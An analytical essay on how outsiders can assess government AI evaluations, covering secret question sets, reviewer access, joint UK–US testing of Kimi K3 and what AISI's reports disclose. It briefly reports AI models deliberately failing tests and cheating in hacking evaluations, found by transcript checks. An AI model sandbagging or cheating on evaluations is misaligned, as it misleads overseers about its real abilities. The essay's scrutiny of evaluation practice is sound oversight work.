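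The omissions limited what readers could conclude from the results. Google compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models. When Reed and colleagues added human experts' scores from other publications, the model beat the experts on three of six tests and was plausibly level with them on the rest, though the humans had faced a harder format on one test. Anthropic used a private test of 33 questions about biological weapons, and readers couldn't tell whether it asked for simple facts or detailed planning. With so few questions, a score of 50% is uncertain by about 17 percentage points either way.

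The questions in the Virology Capabilities Test are restricted. OpenAI reported that its models o1 and o3 both scored 59% on it, which suggests no progress in virology. But OpenAI had used an easier format, in which the model picks a single correct answer. SecureBio recommends asking for every correct answer, and in that format it found that o1 scored 35% and o3 scored 44%. Readers could discover the problem without seeing a question, because OpenAI had disclosed its format and SecureBio had published its own method and results. This is good evidence for Truong and colleagues' view that a public design can give outsiders much of what they need to assess results, although in this case they also needed a second organisation with access to the questions.

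### Sample questions and cleared reviewers

Publishing one example question helps people understand a test, and Reed and colleagues point out that it carries much less risk of contamination than publishing the whole set. But readers can learn almost nothing from it about the other questions, especially if the tester picks a good one to publish.

A random batch of retired questions would be more useful. If outsiders checked 20 of them and found no wrong answers, they could be 95% confident that the error rate in the set was below about 14%. With 60 questions, the limit would fall to about 5%. The tester would have to pick the questions before anyone rechecked them, or it could leave out the bad ones. This could work for ordinary biology questions but not for the most dangerous ones, which stay dangerous after retirement.

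When a test has to stay secret, a few trusted people can be allowed to see it. STREAM lets a company omit sensitive details if it gives them to an independent party that provides a statement about them, and suggests government AI institutes for the role. AISI can't be the independent party for its own tests, so it would need academics with security clearance or another government.

What the reviewers publish matters as much as who they are. Specific findings are useful to the public, for example that reviewers answered 60 random questions before seeing the key and disagreed with it on seven. If reviewers say only that the test is rigorous, the public has to trust another group of people it can't check. Reviewers could also compare the questions with the secret risk model and report how many of its steps the test covers. AISI should disclose who chose and paid the reviewers, for the same reason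 that Bansal and Maini want evaluators to disclose their financial links.

### When two governments agree

Britain and the United States have tested models together since 2024. UK AISI lists joint assessments of Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet in November 2024 and OpenAI's o1 in December. In July 2026 the two institutes assessed the hacking ability of Moonshot's Kimi K3.

UK AISI and CAISI published one set of Kimi K3 results under both names, so readers have no separate British and American scores to check against each other.

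Even two matching scores would prove less than they seem to. Think of each institute's score as the model's true ability, plus an error the institutes share, plus an error of its own:

British score = ability + shared error + British error

American score = ability + shared error + American error

The difference between the scores is the British institute's own error minus the American institute's. The shared error cancels out, so we can't learn anything about it from whether the scores agree. If the shared error is 10 points and each institute's own error is typically about 3, the two scores will usually be within a few points of each other even though both are about 10 points off.

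Two institutes that both use Inspect would share any errors caused by a bug in it, and they will share many more if they also use the same tasks and answer key. If their results agree, that is good evidence that both ran the test correctly, but it does little to show that the test measures the right thing.

The network that Kimi K3 attacked, for example, simulates a company with about 20 machines, and the institutes estimate that a human expert would need roughly 20 hours to complete the attack. They acknowledge that the network has no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, and that its builders deliberately built in a way through. If a third government ran the same test, it would get a similar score and have the same trouble applying it to a well-defended company.

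The better evidence in the Kimi K3 assessment is that two different tests produced the same ranking. Both put GLM-5.2 last, Kimi K3 in the middle and the leading American models first. One of them, ExploitBench, is a public test that Carnegie Mellon University built from real flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in Chrome. The tests have different makers and involve different tasks, so they probably share fewer errors than two similar tests would. Still, two tests that ranked three competitors at random would agree one time in six.

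Two governments could provide a much stronger check by writing their tests separately. They would agree on a description of the hazard, keep their questions from each other, and test the same models. If a model scored well above its rivals on the British test but not on the American one, at least one of the tests would need rechecking. Each institute already does some work alone. CAISI assessed the earlier Kimi K2 Thinking, and AISI planned to run its own hacking tasks on Kimi K3 once Moonshot released the weights.

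Because Kimi K3's weights are public, a university could run the model on ExploitBench and check whether it also gets about 32%. A similar score would be some reason to trust the institutes' competence on the network that nobody else can use. The university would have more trouble repeating the comparison with the American models, because the institutes tested those with their outer safeguards switched off.

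For closed models, outsiders can at least compare government results with other evidence. Epoch AI did this in June 2026 for Claude Mythos Preview, after sceptics accused Anthropic of exaggerating the model's hacking ability. Epoch concluded from the public evidence that the model was about seven months ahead of the trend at exploiting flaws, but that it was unclear how much better the model was at finding them in practice.

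### What AISI's reports disclose

STREAM covers only chemistry and biology, but McCaslin and colleagues expect that it would be fairly easy to extend to hacking. Here is how AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025 and the joint Kimi K3 report compare on some of its main questions, with a row added on reading transcripts:

| What a reader would want | *Frontier AI Trends Report* | Kimi K3 report |
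|---|---|---|
| Number of items | Over 280 questions each for biology and chemistry; no total for hacking tasks | 41 ExploitBench tasks and one 32-step network attack |
| Example item | None | None, but ExploitBench is public |
| Human comparison | Expert scores in biology and chemistry; estimated times for hacking tasks | An estimated time for the network attack |
| Uncertainty | Usually 10 runs per task, with standard errors on some charts | 95% intervals for ExploitBench; 10 runs of the network attack, with no interval |
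| Effort to draw out ability | A warning that scores may be too low, and details of one experiment | A limit of 100 million tokens (pieces of text) per network attack |
| Transcript checks | A search of over 2,700 transcripts for deliberate failure | None mentioned |
| Result that would have changed the conclusion | None | None |

Both reports are fairly good on numbers and candid about their limits. The *Trends Report* also links its results to real risk better, because AISI had a laboratory try some of the protocols that models wrote, to check that its scoring rubric could tell workable ones from unworkable ones. Outsiders can see why this check is worth more than another high score, even without seeing the secret questions.

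Some of the disclosures also let readers spot weaknesses. AISI's headline finding is that models beat PhD-level experts, but its expert group could include people with four or more years in biosecurity policy instead of a doctorate. These people may know little about growing cells. AISI could clear this up by publishing the PhD holders' scores separately.

The uncertainty is probably larger than the charts show. UK AISI explains that its standard errors treat every task as independent, but a model tends to pass or fail tasks that need the same skill together. If a test has 100 tasks in groups of ten, and results within a group have a correlation of 0.2, the true standard error is about 1.7 times the published one. The Kimi K3 report records one completed network attack in ten attempts, which is compatible with a true success rate from under 1% to about 45%.

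The reports give the least information about how much effort went into the tests. In 2024 AISI sorted its tests into three tiers. The quickest are automatic and give low confidence that the testers have seen the model's best work, while the slowest can take several weeks and include trials with people. Neither report labels its results by tier, though doing so would reveal nothing about the questions. The limit on computing can also affect results. The Decoder reports that when Claude Mythos Preview attacked the same simulated network, its performance was still improving when it reached 100 million tokens.

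Such limits make trends hard to read. In November 2025, UK AISI estimated that the length of hacking tasks models could complete was doubling every eight months. In February 2026 it revised this to 4.7 months, which raises the growth over a year from 2.8-fold to 5.9-fold. AISI then found that Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had substantially exceeded both trends. Most of this may be real progress. But AISI has also found that raising the limit on computing changes how fast the most capable models appear to improve, so readers need to know the limit used for each result.

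The most surprising gap is that the institutes didn't mention in their Kimi K3 report whether anybody had checked the runs for cheating. On 21 July 2026, two days before that report came out, UK AISI had reported finding cheating in all of its hacking evaluations. CAISI had advised other testers in December 2025 to consider disclosing whether they had checked for it.
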